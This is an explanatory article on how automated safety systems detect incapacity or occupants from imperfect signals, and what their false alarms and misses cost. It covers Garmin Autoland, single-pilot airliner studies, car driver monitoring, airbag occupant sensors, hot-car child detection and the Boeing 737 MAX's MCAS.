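In October 2023 King Air Magazine described how inactivity triggers Autoland on a King Air, a twin-engine turboprop. If nobody touches a Garmin control for 20 minutes, a message appears on a cockpit display. After another minute the message turns amber and a chime sounds. Thirty seconds later it turns red, the chime sounds again and Autoland begins. If a pilot collapsed just after touching a control, Autoland would begin 21 and a half minutes later.

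Unstable flight can reveal a problem sooner. Garmin's stability protection pushes back when a pilot flies the plane into an unusual attitude. *Hands Off*, from the pilots' association AOPA, reports that the autopilot levels the wings if the pilot keeps resisting for some time, as a disoriented pilot in cloud might. If the pilot then leaves the autopilot in that mode, Autoland activates. This trigger does not help if a pilot collapses quietly while the autopilot is already flying.

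The pressure trigger responds to a cause of incapacity instead of a symptom. When a plane loses cabin pressure at high altitude, the pilot may soon pass out from lack of oxygen, so an emergency descent mode takes the plane down to thicker air. According to *Emergency Autoland Overview* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the system then checks whether the pilot responds and starts Autoland if there is no input. The FAA describes the same check after erratic flying.

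Once active, Autoland holds the wings level, or climbs if high ground is nearby, while it chooses an airport. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the choice takes account of runway dimensions, wind and rain. The system sets the plane's transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a Mayday. After a 25-second pause, which gives controllers time to move other aircraft, it announces "pilot incapacitation", the chosen runway and the minutes until landing.

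AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System* reports that Autoland circles in a holding pattern if it needs time to slow down or descend, then lowers the landing gear and flaps, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. A pilot who is able to fly can cancel it at any point with the autopilot disconnect button.

### The Colorado landing

Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, and both pilots were conscious. Their King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying the pilots immediately put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged when the cabin pressure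 fell below a set limit, and the plane landed safely near Denver.

On the way, the aircraft automatically broadcast that its pilots were incapacitated. The operator said reports of incapacitation were incorrect and blamed them on this message. Controllers had little information to check the message against because, according to the FAA, the pilot had lost communication with them (Good Morning America, 2025).

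A pressure sensor gives the same reading whether the pilots are wearing masks or are unconscious without them. The FAA's responsiveness check should distinguish these situations. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current covered the landing, so it is unclear whether they saw a prompt and did not respond. A sensor for oxygen flowing through a mask could also have helped distinguish the two situations.

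The crew could have cancelled Autoland but decided to leave it on. The operator gave the reasons as cloud, mountains, ice, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the system's all-or-nothing design. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Someone else on the radio replied that changing frequency would mean cancelling Autoland.

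This false takeover did no harm, but it contradicted an assumption behind Autoland's approval, that the pilots would be unable to fly. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that a flight whose pilots are incapacitated has little chance of ending well. Garmin therefore argued that Autoland could meet a lower reliability standard than airliners' automatic landing systems, which carry two or three copies of key equipment. The FAA and EASA generally agreed. Autoland also cannot abandon a bad approach and try again. These compromises are reasonable if the alternative is a crash, but less so if two trained pilots could land the plane themselves.

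The King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but a drop in cabin pressure can activate it even when the crew is able to fly. Garmin said it was learning from the event, and the FAA said it was investigating.

### One pilot awake in cruise

Airliner manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other sleeps. A later step, "single-pilot operations", would have one pilot fly alone for the whole flight. European rules currently require two pilots on all passenger jets. EASA commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, to find out whether either arrangement could be as safe as current two-pilot operations.

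Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, compared today's crews with a lone pilot in scenarios including fire, engine failure and the collapse of the pilot flying. They assumed that the other pilot would be resting for 120 to 150 minutes. The project drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments, one on sleep, fatigue and boredom in an Airbus A320 simulator and one on routine flight and equipment failures in an A350 simulator.

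To match current safety, a monitoring system would have to notice incapacity as well as a fellow pilot does. In a 1971 study cited by Rutten and colleagues, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice subtle incapacitation in a colleague. A co-pilot can see sweating, closing eyes or a change in skin colour, and can ask a question if something seems wrong. The project found no single instrument that measures every kind of incapacity. Eye trackers may work poorly with sunglasses and changing light, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes that record the heart or brain. Software could look for illogical commands, but a pilot in cruise may not need to give any commands for a long time.

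A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed just after a check would be alone until the next one. An attendant might also miss subtle confusion, and cargo flights often have no attendants.

Rutten and colleagues also considered regular prompts, like those that train drivers must answer. Matching a co-pilot's 90-second average would take many prompts. Suppose the system gives a pilot 15 seconds to answer each prompt and declares incapacity after three misses in a row. If a new check starts every 90 seconds and a pilot collapses at a random moment, the next check starts 45 seconds later on average, and the system declares incapacity 45 seconds after that. A 150-minute rest period would include 100 checks. If an alert pilot misses one prompt in 50, independently each time, the system would wrongly declare incapacity about once in 1,250 rest periods.

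Sudden collapse is much rarer than this. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation at around one in a million for airline pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is the risk per flight hour, the system would raise about 320 false alarms for every real collapse. The true ratio could be worse, because a pilot busy enough to miss one prompt may well miss the next two. False alarms are tolerable if they only wake the other pilot, but much less so if they divert an airliner.

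Some of these alarms would sound while the pilot was asleep. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. Fatigue was also the impairment pilots mentioned most often in the survey.

The sleeping pilot is the fallback, but may not be fit to fly straight after waking. Earlier research found that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment showed no effect of sleep inertia on crew performance, but it had few participants. Pilots in the simulator found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period, and several thought it unrealistic, especially for a captain who wakes to an emergency. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot has only 15 to 30 seconds to wake and put on a mask.

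Healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet visits, so some would need to leave their seat before the rest period ended. The study counts a lone pilot who cannot wait as incapacitated. A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, the pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.

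Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that these operations are as safe as flying with two pilots. This does not mean they never could be. Manufacturers told the researchers that aircraft designed for one pilot would include systems to monitor the pilot, but gave no details, so the study could not assess them.

Pilots' unions welcomed the conclusion. The European Cockpit Association said the finding could not be clearer and the idea had stalled for now, according to FLYER, a British aviation magazine. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, went further than the study, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety and doubting that the new risks could ever be managed. On the manufacturers' side, AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reported only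 that Airbus would probably continue its research.

The two-pilot requirement remains in place. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA wants more research and new technology before it pursues single-pilot operations further. EASA is focusing its rulemaking on a "smart cockpit" that monitors alertness and incapacity while two pilots are still flying, and will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves its value in that setting. This order is sensible because a second pilot can say whether each alarm was right and can still fly the aircraft if the system misses a colleague's collapse.

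### Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the automation fails. Older systems monitor the driver with a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel. The force is a proxy for hands on the wheel, which is a proxy for attention. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or hang a weight on the wheel, and an attentive driver with a light grip may set off needless alerts.

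The NTSB found that before an earlier crash in Williston, Florida, Tesla's Autopilot had detected force on the steering wheel for a total of only 25 seconds in the 37 minutes it was on.

A camera facing the driver gives better evidence because it can follow the driver's eyes and head. Ford uses one for BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on selected highways. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car gives a visual alert, usually with a chime. More urgent alerts follow, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph or stops. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, BlueCruise also uses the torque sensor, and the first alert comes after 15 seconds without force.

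Ford designed the camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or intoxication. A separate Ford feature uses variations in the driver's steering to check for drowsiness, but it doesn't have that input while BlueCruise is steering.

### What BlueCruise missed

Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at night in early 2024, killing three people. The NTSB reported on both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Neither driver braked or swerved, and the monitoring software had classified both as attentive.

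A driver using BlueCruise hit a stopped Honda at nearly 75 mph in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February. In the five seconds before the crash, he looked away from the road for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, probably at the navigation screen, and glanced at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. A 0.2-second glance was enough to reset BlueCruise's five-second timer, so a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds out of every 5.1, or 96% of the time, without setting off an alert.

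The camera system had enough information to detect this pattern, but the software did not add up the glances. The driver had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds, and had received two alerts in that time for longer looks away. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, tests for a total of ten seconds looking away from the road within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets its count.

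The second crash happened in Philadelphia on 3 March, at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Alcohol, perhaps together with cannabis, had impaired the driver, and she was probably using a phone. The software recorded that she was looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before the crash. Investigators then seated a test driver in the same position and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The software consistently classified him as looking at the windshield.

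The gaze software could not distinguish watching the road from reading the phone. But the one image the camera saved from two seconds before the crash showed part of a dark object in the driver's left hand. The car therefore had some of the missing information, and better software might have used it. Euro NCAP already tests whether monitoring systems can detect a phone held near the top of the wheel. Alcohol is harder to detect this way because a drunk driver can look straight ahead. The NTSB repeated an earlier call for all new cars to have systems that can limit or prevent driving by an impaired driver, using alcohol detection, advanced driver monitoring or both.

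The driver's attention mattered more because the cars were unlikely to stop on their own. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this design because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but did not activate. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to respond reliably in such conditions. Ford knew of this limitation and relied on the driver to brake, but the monitor meant to keep the driver watching the road did not always do so.

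The NTSB asked Ford to count accumulated glances, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone, and time its alerts to keep drivers' eyes on the road. It also asked the US car safety regulator to require similar monitoring in every new car with this kind of automation. The NTSB credited Ford with using a camera and restricting hands-free driving to suitable roads.

Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations. According to Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Ford also noted that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* adds that Ford pointed to one driver's alcohol impairment. Both points are fair, but they do not answer the NTSB's main objection, which was to the design of a timer that worked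 as Ford intended.

### The Fairfield crash

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car at freeway speed, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Police had closed four lanes with cones and flares while they investigated an earlier fatal crash. The 22-year-old driver told police he had been asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. The system requires constant supervision.

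The driver's account is the main evidence so far. Digital Trends reports that investigators have not independently confirmed that the system was active at impact, although the car's data logs could show whether it was. They also have not established why the car failed to stop. Regulators are separately examining how Tesla's forward-facing cameras perform in poor visibility.

If the driver's account is correct, the car's monitoring either failed to detect that he was asleep or failed to stop the car in time. Tesla relies mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. Tesla warns in the owner's manual that this monitoring does not work when something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 somebody filmed a Tesla driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway with two children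 in the car. There is no evidence yet that any of these conditions affected the monitoring in Fairfield.

### What a false takeover costs

When a camera cannot see the driver's eyes, the designer has to decide whether the car should carry on as normal or treat the eyes as closed. Carrying on will sometimes leave a sleeping driver undetected, while treating hidden eyes as closed will interrupt every alert driver who wears sunglasses. A sensor that works through sunglasses would reduce both errors. Without one, the choice depends on how much harm each interruption does.

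A chime does very little harm, so a monitor can sound one early. Euro NCAP expects a warning after three seconds of looking away, while the Fords gave one after five. Frequent warnings can still become a nuisance, and the NTSB cites a study in which drivers received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

Taking over the car is more dangerous. BlueCruise's last resort is to slow to about 6 mph or stop, which on an interstate at night creates much the same hazard as the stationary cars that the two Fords hit. Designers therefore have a good reason to delay it until several alerts have failed, even though the delay doesn't help a driver who is unconscious. If the car could pull onto the shoulder by itself, an unnecessary takeover would do less harm, and designers could have it take over sooner.

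## Airbags that did not know who was in the seat

Unlike a driver monitor, which can sound a chime and wait for a response, an airbag controller must act on the inputs it already has, because the bag has to inflate in less than a twentieth of a second. In early passenger airbags, those inputs described only the crash. Sensors measured how sharply the car was slowing, and if the deceleration passed a threshold, the controller fired the airbag at full force.

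The crash signal was the same whether the passenger was an adult sitting well back, an unbelted child thrown against the dashboard or a baby in a rear-facing seat. Firing the airbag could save the adult's life but kill either child. Because the controller had no input about the passenger, it could not be set not to fire for the baby without also not firing for the adult.

In September 1995, a Toyota Camry in California was in a crash that changed its speed by less than 10 mph. The airbag killed a five-month-old girl in a correctly fitted rear-facing child seat. Her case appears in *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

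### Who died

An airbag pushes hardest as it starts to inflate. Its cover can strike a person sitting very close as it bursts open, and so can the fabric as it unfolds. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) points out that the victims had all been very close to the airbag when it fired, though they differed in height, weight, sex and age.

A rear-facing seat puts a baby's head in that position from the start. Most of the older children got there because they wore no belt, or wore it wrongly, and slid forward when the driver braked. Passenger airbags had killed 183 children by the end of 2008, including 115 of these unbelted or wrongly belted older children. Driver airbags had killed another eight. The table gives NHTSA's confirmed deaths, which occurred in minor to moderate crashes.

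| Year | Infants in rear-facing seats | Other children | Drivers | Adult passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–92 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1993 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1994 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| 1995 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| 1996 | 6 | 19 | 7 | 2 | 34 |
| 1997 | 4 | 27 | 17 | 4 | 52 |
| 1998 | 5 | 27 | 14 | 2 | 48 |
| 1999 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 24 |
| 2000 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| 2001 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
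| 2002 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| 2003 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| 2004 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 2005 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 2006 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 2007 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2008 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 162 | 92 | 13 | 296 |

Over the same period, NHTSA estimates that airbags saved 28,244 people, or about 95 for every person they killed. The ratio was much lower on the passenger side in the early years. By spring 2000, airbags had saved an estimated 807 front passengers and killed 98, most of them children.

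### Warnings, switches and weaker airbags

NHTSA first warned parents about airbags and child seats in 1991. In 1996 it joined carmakers, insurers and safety groups in a large campaign to move children to the back seat, away from the passenger airbag. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, 78% of parents surveyed in 1996 thought the front seat of a car with a passenger airbag was safe for children aged eight or under. By 2002 only 18% did.

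Some vehicles, such as pickup trucks, have no back seat that can hold a child seat. From 1995 NHTSA let manufacturers fit these vehicles with a switch that turns the passenger airbag off, and from late 1997 other owners with a good reason could apply to have one installed. The switch gives the system the missing input, but the driver has to set it for every trip. A driver who forgets to turn the airbag off endangers a child, and one who forgets to turn it back on leaves the next adult passenger without an airbag.

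In March 1997 NHTSA changed its crash test so that manufacturers could quickly sell less forceful airbags. The 1998 models were the first to use them widely. Peak pressure fell by 13 to 16%, and the pressure rose more slowly. Manufacturers made other changes, such as folding the airbags differently and mounting them further from the occupant. The new airbags still deployed regardless of who was in the seat, but they were less likely to kill a child.

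Crash data through 2004 showed no significant change in the risk of death for drivers or front passengers aged 13 and over after the switch to weaker airbags. *Front Air Bag Nondeployments in Frontal Crashes* also reports that the redesign cut child deaths, apparently without making adults less safe.

### The advanced airbag rule

In May 2000 NHTSA issued a rule that required airbags to work differently for vulnerable occupants or to deploy gently enough not to harm them. Manufacturers phased in these "advanced" airbags from the 2003 model year, and all new light vehicles had to comply by September 2007.

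The rule does not prescribe a sensor. To protect infants, a manufacturer can use a weight or size sensor that suppresses the airbag, or show that the airbag deploys with low risk to a baby in a rear-facing seat. For young children, the manufacturer can also use a system that suppresses the airbag only when the child is too close. For drivers, it can either show that the airbag deploys with low risk or suppress it when the driver is too close.

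In the Federal Register (1998), NHTSA proposed tests with dummies representing children aged 12 months, three years and six years. The tests also use a dummy the size of a small woman, which NHTSA (2004) calls the "5th percentile adult female" because only about 5% of women are smaller. A car that suppresses its airbag for the child dummies must leave it on for the small-woman dummy, so a manufacturer cannot pass the tests by turning it off for every light occupant.

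### How a seat classifies its occupant

Most suppression systems measure the load on the seat. Some have strain gauges in the seat frame, which bend slightly under weight. Others use a fluid-filled bladder under the cushion. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V201* (2026) describes a Ford system in which a hose connects the bladder to the pressure-sensing part. A heavier occupant raises the pressure in the fluid.

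A pattern sensor, a thin mat with many small pressure-sensitive cells, adds information about shape. Software compares the pressure pattern with examples from people and child seats. An adult usually leaves two broad areas of pressure under the thighs and higher pressure under the hip bones, whereas a child seat often leaves straight edges or a rigid outline. Some cars also measure belt tension, because a tight belt pulls a child seat into the cushion and makes it seem heavier.

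The controller sorts these readings into classes and sets the airbag's response before any crash happens. The table shows a typical arrangement, though details vary by manufacturer.

| On the seat | Typical reading | Passenger airbag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Almost no load | Usually off |
| Infant in a rear-facing seat | Light load with the outline of a child seat | Off |
| Child of about three to six | Light load | Off, or low-risk deployment |
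| Older child or very small adult | Between the child and adult ranges | Depends on the manufacturer |
| Small woman or anyone larger | Adult load | On |

European ratings also leave the middle group to the manufacturer. Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026), an automatic system should turn the airbag off for any rear-facing child seat and on for a small adult or anyone larger. The protocol uses 28 kg as the weight of a large six-year-old and 47 kg as the lower limit for an adult. A car earns four points if it sets the airbag automatically, two or three if it prompts the driver to use a switch, and one if the driver must remember to use the switch without a prompt.

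### How much the sensors helped

Annual airbag deaths fell from 52 in 1997 to 14 in 2002, before advanced airbags were common, so occupant sensors can have contributed almost nothing to that decline. It accounted for 38 of the total fall of 51 by 2008.

Moving children to the back seat explains much of the early fall. In crash data from Florida, Maryland and Utah, the share of child passengers up to age three who rode in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001, according to NHTSA. For ages four to seven it fell from 33% to 19%, but for ages eight to twelve only from 39% to 35%. NHTSA considers the move to the back seat the most important change in people's behaviour. Seat belt use also rose, which kept more passengers away from the dashboard.

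Weaker airbags made a large difference too. NHTSA counted 0.234 child deaths per million vehicle-years (one vehicle-year is one car registered for one year) for 1997 models and 0.065 for 1998 models, a drop of 72%. Changes in where families seated their children cannot explain most of this drop, because both groups were on the road over the same period, except for one extra year for the 1997 models, when more children rode in front. A separate comparison of crashes through 2004 found that the redesigned airbags cut deaths caused by airbags in low-speed crashes by 83% among children in the front seat.

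By the 2002 models, the rate was down to 0.009, so sensors could lower it only slightly. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in 2004 or later models. Cars from model years 2000 to 2002 had seven such deaths in about 370 million vehicle-years. At that rate, we would expect about four deaths in the roughly 200 million vehicle-years that the 2004 to 2008 models had accumulated by then.

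If four deaths were expected, the chance of seeing none would be about 2%, which suggests that advanced airbags helped. But the newer cars were on the road only in later years, when fewer young children rode in front. Some of these cars may also have met the rule through low-risk deployment, without an occupant sensor. The sensors probably prevented some deaths, but most of the fall in deaths came from moving children to the back seat and making airbags weaker.

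The sensors still matter for families who put a child in the front seat. In 2001, more than a third of the children aged eight to twelve in those crash data were still riding there. A seat sensor can protect a child even if the driver hasn't read or followed the warning label.

### When weight gives the wrong answer

Weight on the seat roughly indicates what kind of person is sitting there, and the kind of person roughly indicates how close they are to the airbag, but either inference can be wrong.

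A 28 kg child in a 10 kg child seat puts 38 kg on the cushion. A 47 kg woman who rests a fifth of her weight on the floor and armrest puts about the same load on it. A sensor that measures only total load gives the same reading for both, so any threshold will misclassify one of them. A pattern sensor could distinguish the hard base of the child seat from the woman's thighs, but it would do less well with a child on a soft booster cushion.

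Bags cause similar errors. A heavy bag alone on the seat may register as a person, which at worst sets off a seat belt chime or deploys an airbag unnecessarily in a crash. The same bag on a child's lap could push the reading into the adult range and turn the airbag on.

Even a correct weight does not reveal posture. An adult who leans forward to pick something up from the floor still registers as an adult, but is now in the danger zone. Euro NCAP now gives a point to cars that detect a front passenger's head within 20 cm of the dashboard, and another to cars that detect feet on it. A camera or another position sensor is better suited to detecting these postures than a scale in the seat.

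Sensors also break. In February 2024 Honda recalled 750,114 vehicles in the United States over a faulty seat weight sensor, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-064* (2024). In May 2026 it recalled another 98,892 that it had missed. A supplier had temporarily changed the material of the sensor's circuit board, without testing it enough, after a natural disaster hit another supplier's factory. Humidity could then crack a capacitor and cause a short circuit.

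NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V332* (2026) says the airbag in these cars might deploy when it should stay off because the seat holds an infant, a child or a very small adult. A warning light may come on, but the light that normally confirms the airbag is off may stay dark. Honda estimated that 1% of the vehicles in the 2026 recall had the defect. It had received 228 warranty claims and no reports of injuries.

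Ford's recall of 3,170 Bronco Sport and Maverick vehicles in March 2026 involved the opposite failure. A broken fitting let fluid leak from the seat bladder, which disabled the front passenger airbag no matter who was in the seat. NHTSA reports six confirmed breakages and no known injuries. The dashboard shows a fault warning and "Passenger Airbag OFF", so an adult who notices can sit in the back.

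Once the sensor has failed, the controller can't detect who is in the seat, as with early airbags, so neither leaving the airbag on nor turning it off is safe for every passenger. Turning it off, with a clear warning, seems the better fallback. A belted adult still has some protection without an airbag, but an airbag that fires at a baby in a rear-facing seat can kill the baby in an otherwise survivable crash.

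### Children left in parked cars

Whether a child is in the car also matters after it is parked. On an 80°F day, the inside can reach 114°F within half an hour. AccuWeather's *Two hot car deaths reported in US within 48 hours* (2026) cites the safety group Kids and Car Safety, which counted 37 children who died in hot cars in the United States in 2025. The National Road Safety Foundation (2026) reports 31 deaths that year and 1,043 since 1998.

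The most common safeguard treats the opening of a rear door as a sign that a child may be in the car. If someone opens a rear door before the car starts, the car reminds the driver at the end of the trip to check the back seat. This "door logic" needs no new sensor, because the doors already have switches. But the reminder is the same for a baby as for a bag of groceries, and a driver who hears it every day for groceries may start to ignore it.

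The system can also miss a child. If a parent stops for fuel and does not open a rear door, the car gives no reminder at the final destination, Automotive Dive reports. The system also does not help when a child climbs into a parked car alone, which Kids and Car Safety says accounts for 25% of hot-car deaths.

Kids and Car Safety has documented 15 deaths in cars with door-logic reminders, according to AJC's *The technology to prevent hot car deaths exists. Why isn’t it standard?* (2026). These cases show that the reminder can fail, but not how often, because nobody records the children it saves.

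Radar inside the cabin can detect the child directly by sending out weak radio waves and measuring how their reflections change as the child's chest rises and falls. Many of these sensors work at about 60 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 5 millimetres. If a sleeping baby's chest moves one millimetre towards the sensor, the waves' round trip shortens by two millimetres, or two-fifths of a wavelength, which the radar can measure. The waves also pass through blankets and most plastic, so the sensor can detect a baby hidden from a camera.

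With radar, a dog's breathing or wind rocking the car can also set off a false alarm, and metal can block the signal to part of the cabin. A false alarm only makes the owner walk back to the car, but owners may turn off a system that raises too many.

### Rules and ratings

Euro NCAP awards points for child detection only if the car senses a sign of life directly, such as heartbeat, breathing or movement. Euro NCAP does not require radar. The system must cover children up to and including age six and be on by default. When the driver locks a child in, the car has 15 seconds to start a warning that someone nearby can notice. If the child is still there, a stronger warning follows and repeats for at least 20 minutes.

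A car earns more points if it also acts to protect the child. It can run the climate control, unlock the doors or call for help, normally within ten minutes of locking. The protocol also gives a point for detecting a child who climbs into an unlocked car, including one hiding in a footwell. Drivers can disable the system for up to 30 days.

Manufacturers can ignore these ratings and accept a lower score, but the ratings do seem to influence designs. UNECE's *CPD Systems in Euro NCAP Vehicles*, a summary from the UN body that develops international vehicle regulations, reports that direct sensing rose from 12% of rated cars in 2024 to 31% in 2025. Indirect systems fell from 46% to 27% as Euro NCAP stopped rewarding them. All the cars with direct sensing were electric or hybrid, which may help because their large batteries can run the air conditioning while the car is parked.

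A binding international rule is still being drafted. UNECE's *Draft UN Regulation for approval of M1 and N1 vehicles* (July 2026) would require either direct sensing or an enhanced indirect system in cars with rear seats that can hold a child seat. Testers would use stand-ins for a newborn, a three-year-old and a six-year-old. The August 2026 version of UNECE's *Children left in vehicles* was still a work in progress.

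CLEPA, the European parts suppliers' association, argues in *Input for deliberations on Children Left in Light Vehicles* (2026) that door logic alone is not enough. It wants the rule to set performance requirements and leave the choice of technology open. Its members stand to sell more sensors under a strict rule, but the fuel-stop example supports its point about door logic.

A 2021 U.S. law, now in the U.S. Code's *Child safety* section, required a rule within two years that would make new cars alert drivers to check the rear seats. The deadline passed in November 2023, and AJC reported in August 2026 that there was still no rule. In September, *Safety advocates push for backseat technology as AZ ranks fourth* (Warren, 2026) reported that advocates were still campaigning for detection technology in all new vehicles.

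Major carmakers voluntarily agreed in 2019 to make door-logic reminders standard. Their trade group says the technology is now ubiquitous and calls it an important step. Amber Rollins, who runs Kids and Car Safety, calls the agreement an attempt to avoid regulation. She told Automotive Dive that federal officials had verbally committed to propose more than the basic alert the law requires. If the eventual rule requires only a reminder to check the back seat, carmakers could meet it with door logic, which does not detect children.

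## One sensor out of two: the Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a vane on one side of the aircraft reported too steep an angle to the airflow. A vane on the other side measured the same angle and could have exposed a false reading, but MCAS did not compare the two. False readings from a single vane on each flight led to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

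### Angle of attack

The angle of attack is the angle between an aircraft's wings and the oncoming air. Up to a point, a larger angle gives more lift. Beyond that point, the air stops following the top of the wing, and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift.

The 737 MAX has a small vane on each side of its nose that turns to line up with the airflow. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigators, each vane feeds a stall-warning computer and an air data unit on its own side. The air data unit uses the vane's angle to correct the airspeed and altitude readings, and passes the angle to the flight control computer on that side.

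MCAS ran in only one of the two flight control computers at a time. The left computer was active first after the aircraft powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. Both angle-of-attack readings were available on every flight, but MCAS used only the one from the active computer's side.

### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow when the aircraft is close to a stall or turning hard. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to restore the required feel, not to rescue the aircraft as automatic ground collision avoidance does on fighter jets. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

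When the angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with speed, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, so the largest movement took about nine seconds. MCAS moved it back once the angle of attack had fallen.

Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but this also reset it. If the angle reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS gave another command, starting from the stabiliser's current position. On the Lion Air flight, the stabiliser was only about 6 degrees from fully nose-down when MCAS first activated, so three uncorrected commands of 2.5 degrees would have moved it all the way.

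On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stops the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. Boeing turned off this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to push the nose down while the pilot is pulling up. The pilot's pull was therefore another available signal that could not stop MCAS.

### What the vanes reported

The day before the Lion Air crash, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The old sensor had an electrical fault that appeared in the cold. When the aircraft's computers detected it, they removed the captain's speed and altitude readings from the display. The replacement did not have this fault, but a repair had left it reading about 21 degrees too high. The air data unit checks the sensor's circuit but not the accuracy of the angle, so it passed the reading on as valid. KNKT found that the test required after installation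 would have exposed the error, but could not establish that the engineer had done it properly.

The flight recorder shows the left vane reading about 21 degrees higher than the right from the take-off run until the end of the flight. At one point, the left vane read 18 degrees and the right read -3 degrees. MCAS activated when the pilots retracted the flaps, stopped when they extended them again, and resumed after a second retraction. It then pushed the nose down 26 times in six and a half minutes.

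The captain kept control by repeatedly trimming the nose back up. About a minute before the end of the flight, he handed over to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods. The table shows how the commands added up. On the cockpit scale, 0 is fully nose-down, and the stabiliser was at 5.4 when this sequence began.

| Time (UTC) | Command | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | MCAS, nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4 |
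| 23:31:08 | First officer, nose up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, nose down for 3 seconds | 2.9 |
| 23:31:17 | First officer, nose up for 5 seconds in two inputs | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, nose down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, nose up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | MCAS, nose down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft kept descending, and the recording stopped at 23:31:54.

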